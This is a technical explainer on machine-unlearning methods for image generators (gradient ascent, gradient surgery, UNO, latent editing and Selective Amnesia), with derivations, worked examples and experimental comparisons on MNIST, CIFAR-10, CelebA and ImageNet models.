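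Ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the loss has no upper limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that in language models, forgetting improves briefly, then the model keeps drifting further from its starting point and produces gibberish. In a VAE, ascent lowers the ELBO, but this doesn't necessarily lower the likelihood of the forget class.

Ascent does just as badly on image generators. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* tests it as a baseline on generators that turn noise into an image in a single pass. On one CIFAR-10 generator, ascent removed 74% of the forget-class images on average, but FID on the retained classes rose from 4.6 to 147. When the forget class was frogs, ascent removed only 39% of them, and FID still rose to 72.

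### Alternating ascent and descent

One remedy is to follow each ascent step with an ordinary training step on the retained classes:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\begin{cases}\theta_k+\eta\,g_f & k\text{ even},\\ \theta_k-\eta\,g_r & k\text{ odd}.\end{cases}$$

In the example, the second step, $(-1,0)$, lowers the retain loss by 1 but also lowers the forget loss by 0.8, so the model partly relearns the class it was meant to forget. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives the general rule that a training step on retained data undoes forgetting when the dot product of the gradients of the two losses is positive, and helps it when the dot product is negative. Here the two steps add up to $(-0.2,0.6)$, which lowers the retain loss by 0.2 and raises the forget loss by 0.2. Each step alone would have changed its own loss by 1, but the other step cancels four-fifths of that change.

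Many methods put both aims into one loss instead, $\mathcal L_r-\rho\,\mathcal L_f$, where $\rho$ sets the strength of the ascent. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, worked out how far the resulting model ends up from the retrained reference model in linear regression. With a single weight, their formula reduces to

$$\theta-\theta_r=\frac{\rho k}{h-\rho k}\,(\theta_r-\theta_f).$$

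Here $\theta_r$ is the weight that retraining would give, $\theta_f$ is the weight that fits the forget data best, and $h$ and $k$ are the curvatures of the retain and forget losses. With $\rho=0$, the result matches retraining exactly. Any ascent ($\rho>0$) pushes the weight past $\theta_r$. If $h=1$ and $k=0.5$, the overshoot equals the distance between $\theta_r$ and $\theta_f$ at $\rho=1$ and is nine times that distance at $\rho=1.8$. When $\rho\geq 2$, the combined loss has no minimum, so training would never converge.

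Stopping when the forget loss matches that of the retrained reference does not guarantee the same predictions. When Zhao and colleagues tried this on MNIST classifiers with several unlearning methods, the classifiers' predictions differed from the reference's and from one another's.

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 altered CIFAR-10 classifiers with 100 retrained ones for each setting. Most runs either left the classifier almost unchanged or broke it. A few came close to the retrained models for a while, but nobody would have known which learning rate to choose or when to stop without retrained models for comparison.

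Those experiments removed particular images, and part of the argument is weaker for whole classes. A classifier retrained without a few random photographs would still recognise most of them, so raising the loss on them is the wrong aim, but one retrained without any cats would fail on cats. Deciding when to stop is still a problem in both cases.

### Gradient surgery

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Surgery for One-shot Unlearning on Generative Model*, remove the part of the forget gradient that overlaps with the retain gradient before taking the ascent step:

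$$\bar g_f=g_f-\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r,\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta\,\bar g_f.$$

The projection comes from research on training one network for several tasks. The published update has a minus sign, but the stated aim is to raise the forget loss, which requires a plus. In the example, $\bar g_f=(0.8,0.6)-0.8\,(1,0)=(0,0.6)$. A step along it raises the forget loss at a rate of 0.36 and leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order.

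That result holds only to first order, because the loss surface curves. A step of size $\eta$ also changes the retain loss by $\tfrac12\eta^2\,\bar g_f^{\top}H_r\,\bar g_f$, where $H_r$ is the matrix of second derivatives. If the curvature in the second direction is 10, the retain loss rises by $1.8\eta^2$, while the forget loss rises by about $0.36\eta$. At $\eta=0.01$ the rise in retain loss is a twentieth of the rise in forget loss, but at $\eta=0.2$ the two are equal. This would explain why Mandal and Gottwald found the method so sensitive to the learning rate. A VAE lost its other digits within 53 steps at a rate of 0.001 but kept them at 0.00001, though its images could still look quite different from the original model's.

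In the original experiments, Bae and colleagues applied gradient surgery in a single pass through the data. In a VAE trained on the digits 1, 3 and 8, it reduced the share of 1s among generated images from 34.3% to 15.3%, so the class was not fully forgotten. Plain gradient ascent reduced the share only to 26.4% and damaged the images more. In a CelebA model, surgery reduced the share of male faces from 39.4% to 15.0%. Surgery on the digit model took about 13 seconds, compared with 219 seconds to train the original.

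Mandal and Gottwald turn the projection around. They take a training step on the retained classes, after removing the part of it that overlaps with the forget gradient:

$$\bar g_r=g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_f}{\|g_f\|^2}\,g_f,\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\bar g_r.$$

In the example, $\bar g_r=(1,0)-0.8\,(0.8,0.6)=(0.36,-0.48)$. Descent along this vector lowers the retain loss at a rate of 0.36 and leaves the forget loss unchanged. The method therefore trains the model on the retained classes while preventing it, to first order, from improving on the forget class, and it no longer reverses any training. Forgetting then has to come from the usual tendency of networks to lose what they are no longer trained on, which is slow but much safer. This version kept the other digits intact over 530 steps at both learning rates.

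A third option is to combine the two projections, as *Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ko, Li and colleagues, 2024) does when the aims conflict. The step becomes $\bar g_f-\bar g_r=(-0.36,1.08)$, which lowers the retain loss by 0.36 and raises the forget loss by 0.36. In this example, the step has the same direction as plain ascent plus descent, $(-0.2,0.6)$, because the two gradients are equally long. Combining the projections helps when one gradient is much longer than the other. If $g_f$ were $(8,6)$, plain ascent plus descent would give $(7,6)$ and raise the retain loss by 7. With both projections, the step would be $(-0.36,6.48)$, which would still lower the retain loss by 0.36.

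Ko and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 diffusion models, forgetting each of the ten classes in turn. They capped the forget loss so that ascent could not increase it without limit. Three methods eliminated the forget class, according to their classifier, which had an extra option for "random noise": plain ascent plus descent (FID 14.1), surgery (9.8), and surgery with more varied retained images (6.5). Ascent plus descent can evidently work tolerably with a cap and some tuning.

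The choice of retained images mattered even more than the surgery. When Ko and colleagues took them only from the two classes most like the forget class, the FID of their full method was 94.3, compared with 10.5 when they spread the same number of images evenly over all nine retained classes. A projection protects only the classes that contribute to $g_r$, so sampling only the similar classes left the others unprotected, even though the similar classes are the ones most at risk.

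Gradient surgery can't help when the gradients for the forget class and the retained classes point in exactly the same direction. Every step that harms the forget class then harms the retained classes too, so the projection leaves no update. *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025) proposes allowing a small rise in the retain loss in this case so that forgetting can continue.

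### UNO

Surgery works best when the gradients are already close to perpendicular. UNO, short for "unlearning via orthogonalization", changes the weights so that they become so. Mandal and Gottwald add the squared cosine between the gradients to the loss on the retained classes:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{UNO}}=\mathcal L_r+\beta_o\cos^2\vartheta,\qquad \cos\vartheta=\frac{g_r\cdot g_f}{\|g_r\|\,\|g_f\|}.$$

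In the example the extra term starts at $0.64\,\beta_o$. Lowering it requires knowing how the gradients themselves change with the weights, so second derivatives enter the update:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,g_r-2\beta_o\eta\,\frac{g_r\cdot g_f}{\|g_r\|^2\|g_f\|^2}\big[H_r\,\bar g_f+H_f\,\bar g_r\big].$$

The bracket is the sum of the two projected gradients from surgery, each multiplied by the other dataset's curvature matrix. If both matrices are the identity, for example, the bracket is $(0,0.6)+(0.36,-0.48)=(0.36,0.12)$. Subtracting that vector from the weights changes the gradients to $(0.64,-0.12)$ and $(0.44,0.48)$, and the cosine between them falls from 0.80 to 0.53.

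The extra term does not specify which class to forget, because swapping the forget data and the retained data would leave it unchanged. In this illustration, it lowers both losses equally. Only the first term, $\mathcal L_r$, favours the retained classes. With $\beta_o=0$, UNO is just further training on those classes.

A variant called UNO-S alternates UNO steps with the descent form of surgery. Both variants need extra computation, but software can multiply a curvature matrix by a vector without building the matrix, and the computation this takes is proportional to one pass through the network. In the MNIST experiment, a UNO step took 20.5 milliseconds and a surgery step took 7.1.

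It is less clear why UNO works. In the retriever experiment, the extra term shrank to about a hundredth of the retain loss within three steps, and the cosine then stopped falling well before it reached zero. The cosine also fell under ordinary surgery, which has no such term. Mandal and Gottwald suggest that the curvature information speeds up the learning of the retained classes. That is plausible, but they didn't compare UNO with any other method that uses curvature.

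### Moving the latent vector instead

*Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs* (Moon, Cho and Kim, 2024) presents a method that works without raising any loss. It applies to VAEs and to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which also turn a latent vector into an image but are trained against a second network, which is trained to detect fakes. The method relies on the observation that a visible feature, such as a fringe or glasses, often corresponds to a direction in latent space.

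First, a person or a classifier sorts some generated images into those with the feature and those without. The target vector $z_e$ is the average latent vector of the first group minus that of the second. The projection of any latent vector $z$ onto $z_e$, $p(z)=z_e^{\top}z/\|z_e\|$, measures how strongly the feature is present. A threshold $t$, computed from the average projections of the two groups, separates latent vectors that produce the feature from those that don't.

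Moon and colleagues then train a copy $g$ of the original generator $f$ to satisfy

$$g(z)\approx\begin{cases}f(z) & \text{if } p(z)<t,\\ f\big(z-(p(z)-t)\,z_e\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The copy should produce the same image as the original when the feature is absent. When the feature is present, it should produce the image the original would generate from a latent vector shifted back toward the threshold. The loss compares pixels and local structure. Because the frozen original generates every target, the copy always has a coherent image to imitate.

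The method worked well on features that fit this description. In an MNIST VAE, the share of images with thick strokes fell from 9.5% to 1.0%, while FID rose only from 23.4 to 23.7. In StyleGAN, a GAN that generates high-resolution faces, the share with glasses fell from 6.2% to 0.2%, and FID rose from 20.9 to 23.9. Beards were harder to remove from a CelebA VAE. They still appeared in 2.4% of images afterwards, compared with 1.1% for a model trained without bearded faces. Moon and colleagues call that model an oracle, but they started it from the original weights, so it isn't a retrained reference model.

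The main weakness is that one direction can encode several features. When 13 volunteers compared faces before and after glasses were removed, they judged that nothing else had changed in only 45% of cases. People with glasses in the training photographs tended to be older, so removing glasses also changed apparent age.

### Tests on digits and faces

Mandal and Gottwald compared these methods on two VAEs without labels. The first had 0.6 million weights and a two-dimensional latent space. They trained it on MNIST, then made it forget the digit 1. The second had 8.7 million weights and produced 64-by-64-pixel CelebA faces. They made it forget male faces, which were about 29% of its output. They ran each method ten times, for 530 steps on MNIST and 659 on CelebA, and timed how long the share of forget-class images took to drop below 2%.

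| Method | MNIST time (s) | MNIST FID | CelebA time (s) | CelebA FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 20.7 | – | 166.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.024 | 612.3 | failed | – |
| Ascent and descent | 0.025 | 266.9 | failed | – |
| Surgery (descent form) | 1.016 | 23.0 | target not reached | 176.0 |
| UNO | 0.055 | 21.8 | 0.527 | 174.3 |
| UNO-S | 0.041 | 21.8 | 0.283 | 177.1 |
| Moon and colleagues | 0.065 | 25.1 | 7.827 | 172.9 |

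Plain ascent was the fastest on MNIST, but its FID was 612, and none of the other digits was recognisable after 49 steps. Alternating ascent with descent didn't prevent this, and on CelebA both methods became numerically unstable and produced white images. UNO and UNO-S met the target in about three steps, with almost no loss of quality on MNIST. The 1s usually turned into other digits and the male faces into female ones.

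The gap between UNO and surgery on MNIST is smaller than the times suggest. Surgery reduced the share of 1s to 5% in only five steps. Most of its one second went on getting from there to below 2%, which is about the error rate of the classifier used to count them. The time also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.9 seconds. The difference is more convincing on CelebA, where surgery still produced about 4% male faces after all 659 steps, while UNO reached the target in three.

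The CelebA results are less informative about image quality. The original model's FID of 166 was already very poor, so a rise of eight or ten points is hard to interpret.

Access to a classifier removes much of UNO's advantage. Mandal and Gottwald also tried a loss term that penalises the model whenever the classifier recognises the forget class among its samples. With this term, surgery took 0.021 seconds on MNIST and 0.181 on CelebA, faster than UNO on both, although FID was slightly worse. However, a classifier used in training no longer provides an independent test of the result.

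Moon and colleagues' method did respectably here, but it did very badly when Bae and colleagues reproduced it for an earlier comparison. The share of 1s stayed at 34%, and the CelebA model produced only male faces. Differences in the implementations may explain the different results. Mandal and Gottwald computed the latent direction from real images of both groups, which is easier than sorting generated ones. Even so, the method needed about 500 steps on CelebA. A class such as "male" involves many features, so a single direction probably captures it less well than it captures glasses.

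### Replacing one retriever with another

For ImageNet, Mandal and Gottwald used DiT-XL/2, which takes labels, and set a different task. They trained it to draw Labradors in response to the label for golden retrievers. With $c_f$ for the golden retriever label, $c_t$ for the Labrador label and $D_t$ for the Labrador photographs, the loss is

$$\mathcal L^R=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\Big[\mathcal L(\theta,x\mid c_f)+\mathcal L(\theta,x\mid c_t)\Big].$$

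This loss replaces $\mathcal L_r$ in surgery and UNO. Gradient ascent and ascent-descent collapsed again. The other methods all reached the lenient target of fewer than 18% golden retrievers. UNO took 6.4 seconds, UNO-S 6.5 and surgery 7.6, a difference well within the variation between runs. Their FID stayed between 11.8 and 12.3, compared with 12.7 for the original model. ESD, a concept-erasure method built on classifier-free guidance, took 2.0 seconds at its stronger setting, with an FID of 13.1.

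The large speed advantage seen with the VAEs nearly disappears on the one big model. UNO still needed the fewest steps, about four compared with eleven for surgery, but each of its steps took more than twice as long. Mandal and Gottwald think the task was easier, since it involved two classes and told the model what to draw instead. The comparison has no run that minimises $\mathcal L^R$ alone, so it's hard to say how much either surgery or UNO contributed.

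UNO-S also replaced golden retrievers with mopeds, which have little in common with dogs. It worked with as few as 13 photographs of one of the two classes, though the generated images were less varied when the replacement class was the one with only 13.

### What data the methods need

Gradient ascent needs only images of the forget class. Every method that protects the retained classes through $g_r$, including UNO, also needs images of the retained classes. A small sample can be enough. Ko and colleagues used 50 images from each retained CIFAR-10 class, or 1% of the data. But the sample has to cover everything the model should keep, which is easy with nine labelled classes and much harder with a model that responds to any prompt.

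The images can be generated. Ko and colleagues had a language model write varied prompts with and without the unwanted concept, then used Stable Diffusion to generate both sets of images before altering it. Moon and colleagues designed their method for developers who no longer have the training data, and it needs only generated images and someone to sort them. In their StyleGAN study, each volunteer sorted 500 faces in about five minutes.

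## How does Selective Amnesia work?

Selective Amnesia borrows from continual learning, which studies how to teach a network new tasks without making it forget old ones. Heng and Soh use the same tools to make a model forget one class and keep the rest. They train the model to draw something else when given the label of the class to be forgotten, and to go on drawing the other classes as before. A penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most to the model's output. The whole procedure runs on images that the model generates itself.

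### Elastic weight consolidation

The penalty comes from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016). A network that learns task A and then task B usually gets much worse at A, because training on B overwrites weights that A depended on. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes those weights harder to change.

Its derivation asks which weights $\theta$ are most probable given the data. If the two datasets are independent once the weights are fixed, Bayes' rule gives

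$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)+C,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\theta$. Everything that task A contributes is in $p(\theta\mid D_A)$, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a bell curve centred on $\theta_A^*$, the weights that training on A produced. This is the Laplace approximation, and it turns the loss for task B into

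$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2 .$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The *Fisher information* $F_i$ measures how strongly weight $i$ affects the log-probability of the data:

$$F_i=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log p(D\mid\theta)\Big)^2\Big]\quad\text{at }\theta=\theta_A^* .$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that holds each weight near its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that mattered more to task A. If one weight has $F=10$ and another has $F=0.1$, the second can move ten times as far for the same penalty. The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so EWC keeps only the diagonal.

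In a test of EWC on MNIST, each task shuffled the pixels in a different fixed order. With plain training, the network lost its performance on earlier tasks. A penalty of equal strength on every weight preserved that performance better but kept the network from learning the new task properly. With EWC, the network learned the new task and still performed well on the earlier ones.

### The posterior without the forget class

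Heng and Soh start from a model with weights $\theta^*$ that has already learned both the forget data $D_f$ and the retained data $D_r$. The same rule gives

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_f,D_r)=\log p(D_f\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_r)+C.$$

They want the weights that would be most probable if the model had seen only $D_r$, so they solve for that term and apply the Laplace approximation to the posterior given all the data:

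$$\log p(\theta\mid D_r)\approx-\log p(x_f\mid\theta,c_f)-\lambda\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2+C.$$

Maximising this lowers the likelihood of the forget-class images $x_f$ under their label $c_f$, and the penalty keeps the weights near their old values.

A model with one weight shows that this formula can reproduce retraining exactly. Suppose the model is a bell curve of variance 1 with an unknown centre $\theta$, fitted to ten measurements. The nine to retain average 2, and the one to forget is 12, so the original fit is $\theta^*=3$. Apart from constants, the formula becomes

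$$\tfrac12(\theta-12)^2-\tfrac{K}{2}(\theta-3)^2,\qquad K=\lambda F .$$

Ten measurements have a total Fisher information of 10, so $\lambda=1$ gives $K=10$. The maximum is then at $\theta=2$, the average of the nine retained measurements. At $K=100$ the penalty is so strong that the estimate only moves to 2.91, and at $K=5$ it is weak enough that the estimate overshoots to 0.75. At $K=1$ or below there is no maximum, so training would push the weight away without limit.

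A neural network's log-likelihood isn't quadratic, and the diagonal approximation ignores how weights interact. The right $\lambda$ is therefore unknown in advance, so Heng and Soh tune it.

### Replay

This objective includes no images of the retained classes, and in preliminary experiments Heng and Soh found that the model gradually lost its ability to generate them. They fixed this with *generative replay*, which Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) developed for classifiers in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*. A generator learns to imitate the data from earlier tasks. The classifier then trains on a mixture of real images from the new task and generated images from the old ones, which the previous classifier labels.

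Images from a good generator can be a good substitute for real ones. Shin and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on real digits, then trained four more in sequence, each on digits and labels produced by the previous generator and classifier. Accuracy fell only from 98.81% to 98.56%. In another experiment, replaying random noise instead of realistic images did nothing to prevent forgetting.

An image generator can supply its own replay data. To bring it into the derivation, Heng and Soh add $\log p(D_r\mid\theta)$ to both sides of the formula for $\log p(\theta\mid D_r)$. By Bayes' rule, the left side becomes

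$$\log p(\theta\mid D_r)+\log p(D_r\mid\theta)=2\log p(\theta\mid D_r)-\log p(\theta)+C.$$

Dividing by two gives

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_r)\approx\tfrac12\Big[-\log p(x_f\mid\theta,c_f)-\lambda\sum_i\tfrac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2+\log p(x_r\mid\theta,c_r)+\log p(\theta)\Big]+C.$$

Selective Amnesia uses a uniform prior $p(\theta)$, so the prior drops out, and the factor of one half doesn't affect where the maximum lies. This leaves the earlier objective plus ordinary training on the retained classes.

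If the Laplace approximation were exact, replay would change nothing, because the earlier formula would already have its maximum at the retrained weights. Replay helps when the approximation is poor or $\lambda$ is wrong. In the example with ten measurements, replay leaves the estimate at 2 when $K=10$. When $K=5$, it moves the estimate from 0.75 to 1.62, much closer to the right value. When $K=1$, training previously had no stopping point, and replay creates a maximum at 1.

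### Why it needs no training data

The objective contains averages over forget-class images and retained images, and the Fisher information is also an average over images. Heng and Soh estimate all of them with samples from a frozen copy of the original model. The Fisher information is defined using data drawn from the model's own distribution, so estimating it from these samples requires no compromise.

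For the MNIST VAE, which generates images quickly, Selective Amnesia used 50,000 samples to estimate the Fisher information and drew fresh replay images throughout training. Diffusion models are much slower, so it generated 5,000 images once and used them for both purposes.

The method depends on labels, because the engineer uses them to choose which class the frozen copy generates. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* applies Selective Amnesia to generators without labels, and needs a separate classifier to find the random inputs that produce the forget class. Replay also can't restore anything the original model missed. If the original model never draws frogs from below, the replay images won't show that view.

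### Why lowering the ELBO can fail

The other problem is that the objective requires lowering the likelihood of the forget class, but VAEs and diffusion models provide only the ELBO, which can fall while the likelihood stays the same. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that the gap between the two in a VAE is the encoder's error. Training can therefore lower the ELBO just by making the encoder worse.

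Suppose a tiny VAE has a latent variable $z$ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Given $z=0$, the decoder produces a certain picture of a zero with probability 0.9, and given $z=1$ it does so with probability 0.1. The picture's overall probability is 0.5. A perfect encoder assigns probability 0.9 to $z=0$ given the picture, and the ELBO then equals the log-likelihood.

| Change | Probability of the picture | Log-likelihood | ELBO |
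|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Encoder always guesses $z=1$ | 0.50 | −0.69 | −3.00 |
| Same, and the decoder's 0.1 becomes 0.000001 | 0.45 | −0.80 | −14.51 |

Spoiling the encoder lowers the ELBO by 2.3 without changing any generated images, because the encoder isn't used in generation. Changing the decoder as well lowers the ELBO much further, but the model still draws the picture 45% of the time. The ELBO could fall without limit as the smaller probability approaches zero.

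A diffusion model's noising process is fixed, so it has no trained encoder to spoil, but its bound can also loosen. Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, encountered this problem when they tried to make wrong answers less likely in text diffusion models. In their small example, $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities that a model assigns to a word when different amounts of the surrounding text are hidden, and the ELBO is $\tfrac12(\ln a+\ln b)$. Its slope is $1/(2a)$ with respect to $a$ and $1/(2b)$ with respect to $b$. With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, the slopes are 0.56 and 5, so training mostly lowers $b$, which was already small. Once $b$ reaches zero, the ELBO is minus infinity, even if $a$ is still 0.9.

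One proposal is to lower an upper bound on the likelihood instead of the ELBO. The likelihood can't exceed its upper bound, so lowering the bound far enough forces the likelihood down, but the upper bound is harder to estimate. In a test on number puzzles, the model solved 67.1% when the ELBO was used for wrong answers, 66.8% with the upper bound, and 69.9% with an even mixture of the two.

Heng and Soh tried lowering the ELBO directly on their MNIST VAE. The model still generated zeros, and its other digits became much worse despite the replay term. A loosening bound would explain why the zeros remained. The other digits may have become worse partly because lowering the ELBO is a form of gradient ascent, which has no natural stopping point.

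### The surrogate objective

Their solution is to give the model something else to draw. They choose a surrogate distribution $q(x\mid c_f)$ and train the model to produce it for the forget label. This replaces the term that lowers a likelihood with one that raises a likelihood, for which the ELBO is a suitable stand-in. The final objective, which training maximises, is

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim q(x\mid c_f)}\big[\mathrm{ELBO}(x\mid\theta,c_f)\big]-\lambda\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2+\mathbb E_{x_r,c_r}\big[\mathrm{ELBO}(x_r\mid\theta,c_r)\big].$$

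For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, the surrogate is static, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In a diffusion model, raising the ELBO means lowering the denoising error, so training minimises

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_f)\big\|^2+\mathbb E_{x_r,c_r}\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_{r,t},t,c_r)\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 .$$

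Here $x_t$ and $x_{r,t}$ are the noisy versions of a surrogate image and a replay image. The model learns to recover static from a noisier version of it when the label is "airplane", and to recover a frog image it generated earlier when the label is "frog".

The forgetting stage is much shorter than the original training. It took 10,000 steps for the MNIST model, compared with 100,000 for the original training. The CIFAR-10 model took 20,000 steps, compared with 800,000, and the STL-10 model took 20,000, compared with 250,000.

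The surrogate weakens the final objective's connection to the Bayesian derivation, because training on the retained data alone would not produce static for the label 0. The objective is therefore better judged by its results than by its derivation.

### The theorem

Heng and Soh do prove a result about the replacement. Write $p(x)$ for the true distribution of forget-class images and $r_\theta(x)$ for the model's distribution under the forget label. They assume that the original model has learned its data perfectly, so that $r_{\theta^*}=p$. Let $\theta^q$ be the weights that maximise $\mathbb E_q[\log r_\theta(x)]$, the expected log-likelihood of the surrogate images. Theorem 1 is

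$$\mathbb E_p[\log r_{\theta^q}(x)]\le\mathbb E_p[\log r_{\theta^*}(x)].$$

Training on the surrogate alone, carried to its optimum, therefore can't raise the average log-likelihood of real forget-class images. Corollary 1 gives the size of the drop when the model also learns the surrogate perfectly:

$$\mathbb E_p[\log r_{\theta^q}(x)]-\mathbb E_p[\log r_{\theta^*}(x)]=-D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The proof is short. Since $r_{\theta^*}=p$, the change in expected log-likelihood is

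$$\mathbb E_p\Big[\log\frac{r_{\theta^q}(x)}{p(x)}\Big]=-D_{KL}\big(p\,\|\,r_{\theta^q}\big)\le 0,$$

because a KL divergence is never negative. Substituting $r_{\theta^q}=q$ gives the corollary.

The proof of the theorem doesn't depend on $\theta^q$ having come from training on a surrogate. If the original model is perfect, no change to its weights can raise the expected log-likelihood of the forget class. The corollary is more informative because it links the drop in log-likelihood to the choice of $q$.

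### What the theorem leaves open

Suppose that, for the label 0, a model draws a zero 90% of the time and a blank page 10% of the time, so $p=(0.9,0.1)$. With the surrogate $q=(0.5,0.5)$, the expected log-likelihood falls by

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.368 .$$

With $q=(0.1,0.9)$ it falls by 1.758. The theorem holds in both cases, but a lower likelihood doesn't mean the class has disappeared, since half of the samples are still zeros under the first surrogate and a tenth are under the second.

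Heng and Soh suggest the uniform distribution partly because it is intuitively far from natural images, although in this example it is the closer of the two surrogates. With real images, uniform noise is still safe in one respect, because hundreds of random pixels will almost never form a zero. Realistic pictures are a riskier surrogate because some may resemble what the model is supposed to forget.

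A large drop in likelihood doesn't guarantee forgetting either. A model that drew every zero with much thinner strokes could assign a tiny likelihood to the original images, but all its outputs would still be zeros. The theorem is about the probability of the original images, which is only loosely related to how often the model draws the class.

The theorem also covers only the surrogate term, so it gives no guarantee about where training on the full objective, which adds replay and the penalty, ends up. In the two-outcome model, if the only weight is the log-odds of drawing a zero, its Fisher information is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. With a surrogate of $(0.5,0.5)$ and $\lambda=10$, the surrogate term and the penalty balance when the model still draws a zero 86% of the time. A large network has many weights that it can change with a smaller penalty, so the penalty should obstruct forgetting less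 than it does here.

Finally, the theorem concerns only the forget label. It doesn't limit what the model generates for any other label, or what a diffusion model generates when the label is blank.

### Results on small datasets

Heng and Soh tested the method on the digit 0 in MNIST and on airplanes in CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They used $\lambda=100$ for the MNIST model and $\lambda=10$ for the two diffusion models. The probability and entropy come from a classifier's predictions on 500 images per model, and the other scores cover the nine retained classes.

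| Model | Probability of forget class | Entropy | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original | 0.967 | 0.103 | – | – | – |
| MNIST, after forgetting | 0.058 | 2.19 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, original | 0.979 | 0.029 | 9.67 | 0.390 | 0.788 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained on nine classes | – | – | 9.46 | 0.399 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-10, after forgetting | 0.156 | 1.47 | 9.08 | 0.412 | 0.767 |
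| STL-10, original | 0.987 | 0.042 | 14.5 | 0.356 | 0.796 |
| STL-10, retrained on nine classes | – | – | 14.5 | 0.360 | 0.803 |
| STL-10, after forgetting | 0.019 | 1.80 | 18.0 | 0.378 | 0.713 |

All three models largely stopped generating the class and produced static when given its label. The MNIST model came closest to the maximum entropy of 2.30, though that score also depends on how each classifier responds to static.

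On CIFAR-10, the retained classes were well preserved, even compared with the retrained reference. On STL-10, the loss of variety was clearer, with recall falling from 0.796 to 0.713 and FID rising by 3.5 points.

Heng and Soh suggest that 5,000 replay images were too few for STL-10. That is plausible, but the CIFAR-10 model also had only 5,000, in place of 45,000 real images of the retained classes, and it lost much less variety. STL-10 may need more examples because its images are larger, at 64 by 64 pixels instead of 32 by 32.

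Another possible cause is classifier-free guidance, which makes images clearer but less varied. Heng and Soh used it to sample their diffusion models. If they also used it to generate the replay images, the model trained on images that were less varied than its original training data. That would raise precision and lower recall, as happened on both datasets.

### Removing replay or weakening the penalty

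They also varied the method on CIFAR-10 to see which parts mattered.

| Setting | Probability of airplane | Entropy | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=1$ | 0.700 | 0.977 | 19.3 | 0.286 | 0.770 |
| $\lambda=10$ | 0.156 | 1.47 | 9.08 | 0.412 | 0.767 |
| $\lambda=50$ | 0.142 | 1.17 | 8.41 | 0.428 | 0.760 |
| $\lambda=100$ | 0.235 | 1.07 | 8.33 | 0.429 | 0.758 |
| $\lambda=10$, no replay | 0.737 | 0.893 | 126 | 0.030 | 0.268 |

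Replay is essential because the penalty alone didn't preserve the classes the model was meant to keep. Without replay, FID rose to 126 and precision fell almost to zero.

A weak penalty also did badly. At $\lambda=1$, FID was 19.3 and the classifier gave an average airplane probability of 70%, suggesting that the class largely remained. That probability is odd because a weaker penalty leaves the model freer to learn the surrogate, so it should forget more.

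The classifier may be wrong. Heng and Soh remark that samples from the models with $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=10$ are hard to tell apart by eye, which would be surprising if one model still generated airplanes most of the time and the other generated static. The classifier may instead have been reacting to small differences in the static, or to plain backgrounds that look like sky. The same could be true of the 73.7% without replay. If so, those rows are better evidence of damaged images than of failed forgetting.

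A simpler explanation for the rise in the airplane probability at $\lambda=100$ is that the penalty also protects weights that matter for drawing airplanes, because Heng and Soh compute the Fisher information over all ten classes, as their derivation requires. A strong enough penalty should therefore preserve some of the class. This may be the source of the information leak they suspect.

These tests don't include a run with no penalty at all, so it's hard to say how much the Fisher weights add to replay.

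### How good are the Fisher weights?

Later work gives reasons to doubt the diagonal approximation in diffusion models. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained an MNIST diffusion model small enough to compute the full Fisher matrix. They compared the matrix with its diagonal and found a relative error close to 1, the error an all-zero matrix would have, at every noise level they measured.

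They trace this to the gradients of individual images. When an image is very noisy, the denoiser's task is nearly the same whatever the image shows, so the gradients all point in about the same direction. If that direction is $\mu$, the Fisher matrix is roughly a multiple of $\mu\mu^\top$. With two weights and $\mu=(1,1)$, for example,

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad F_{\text{diag}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

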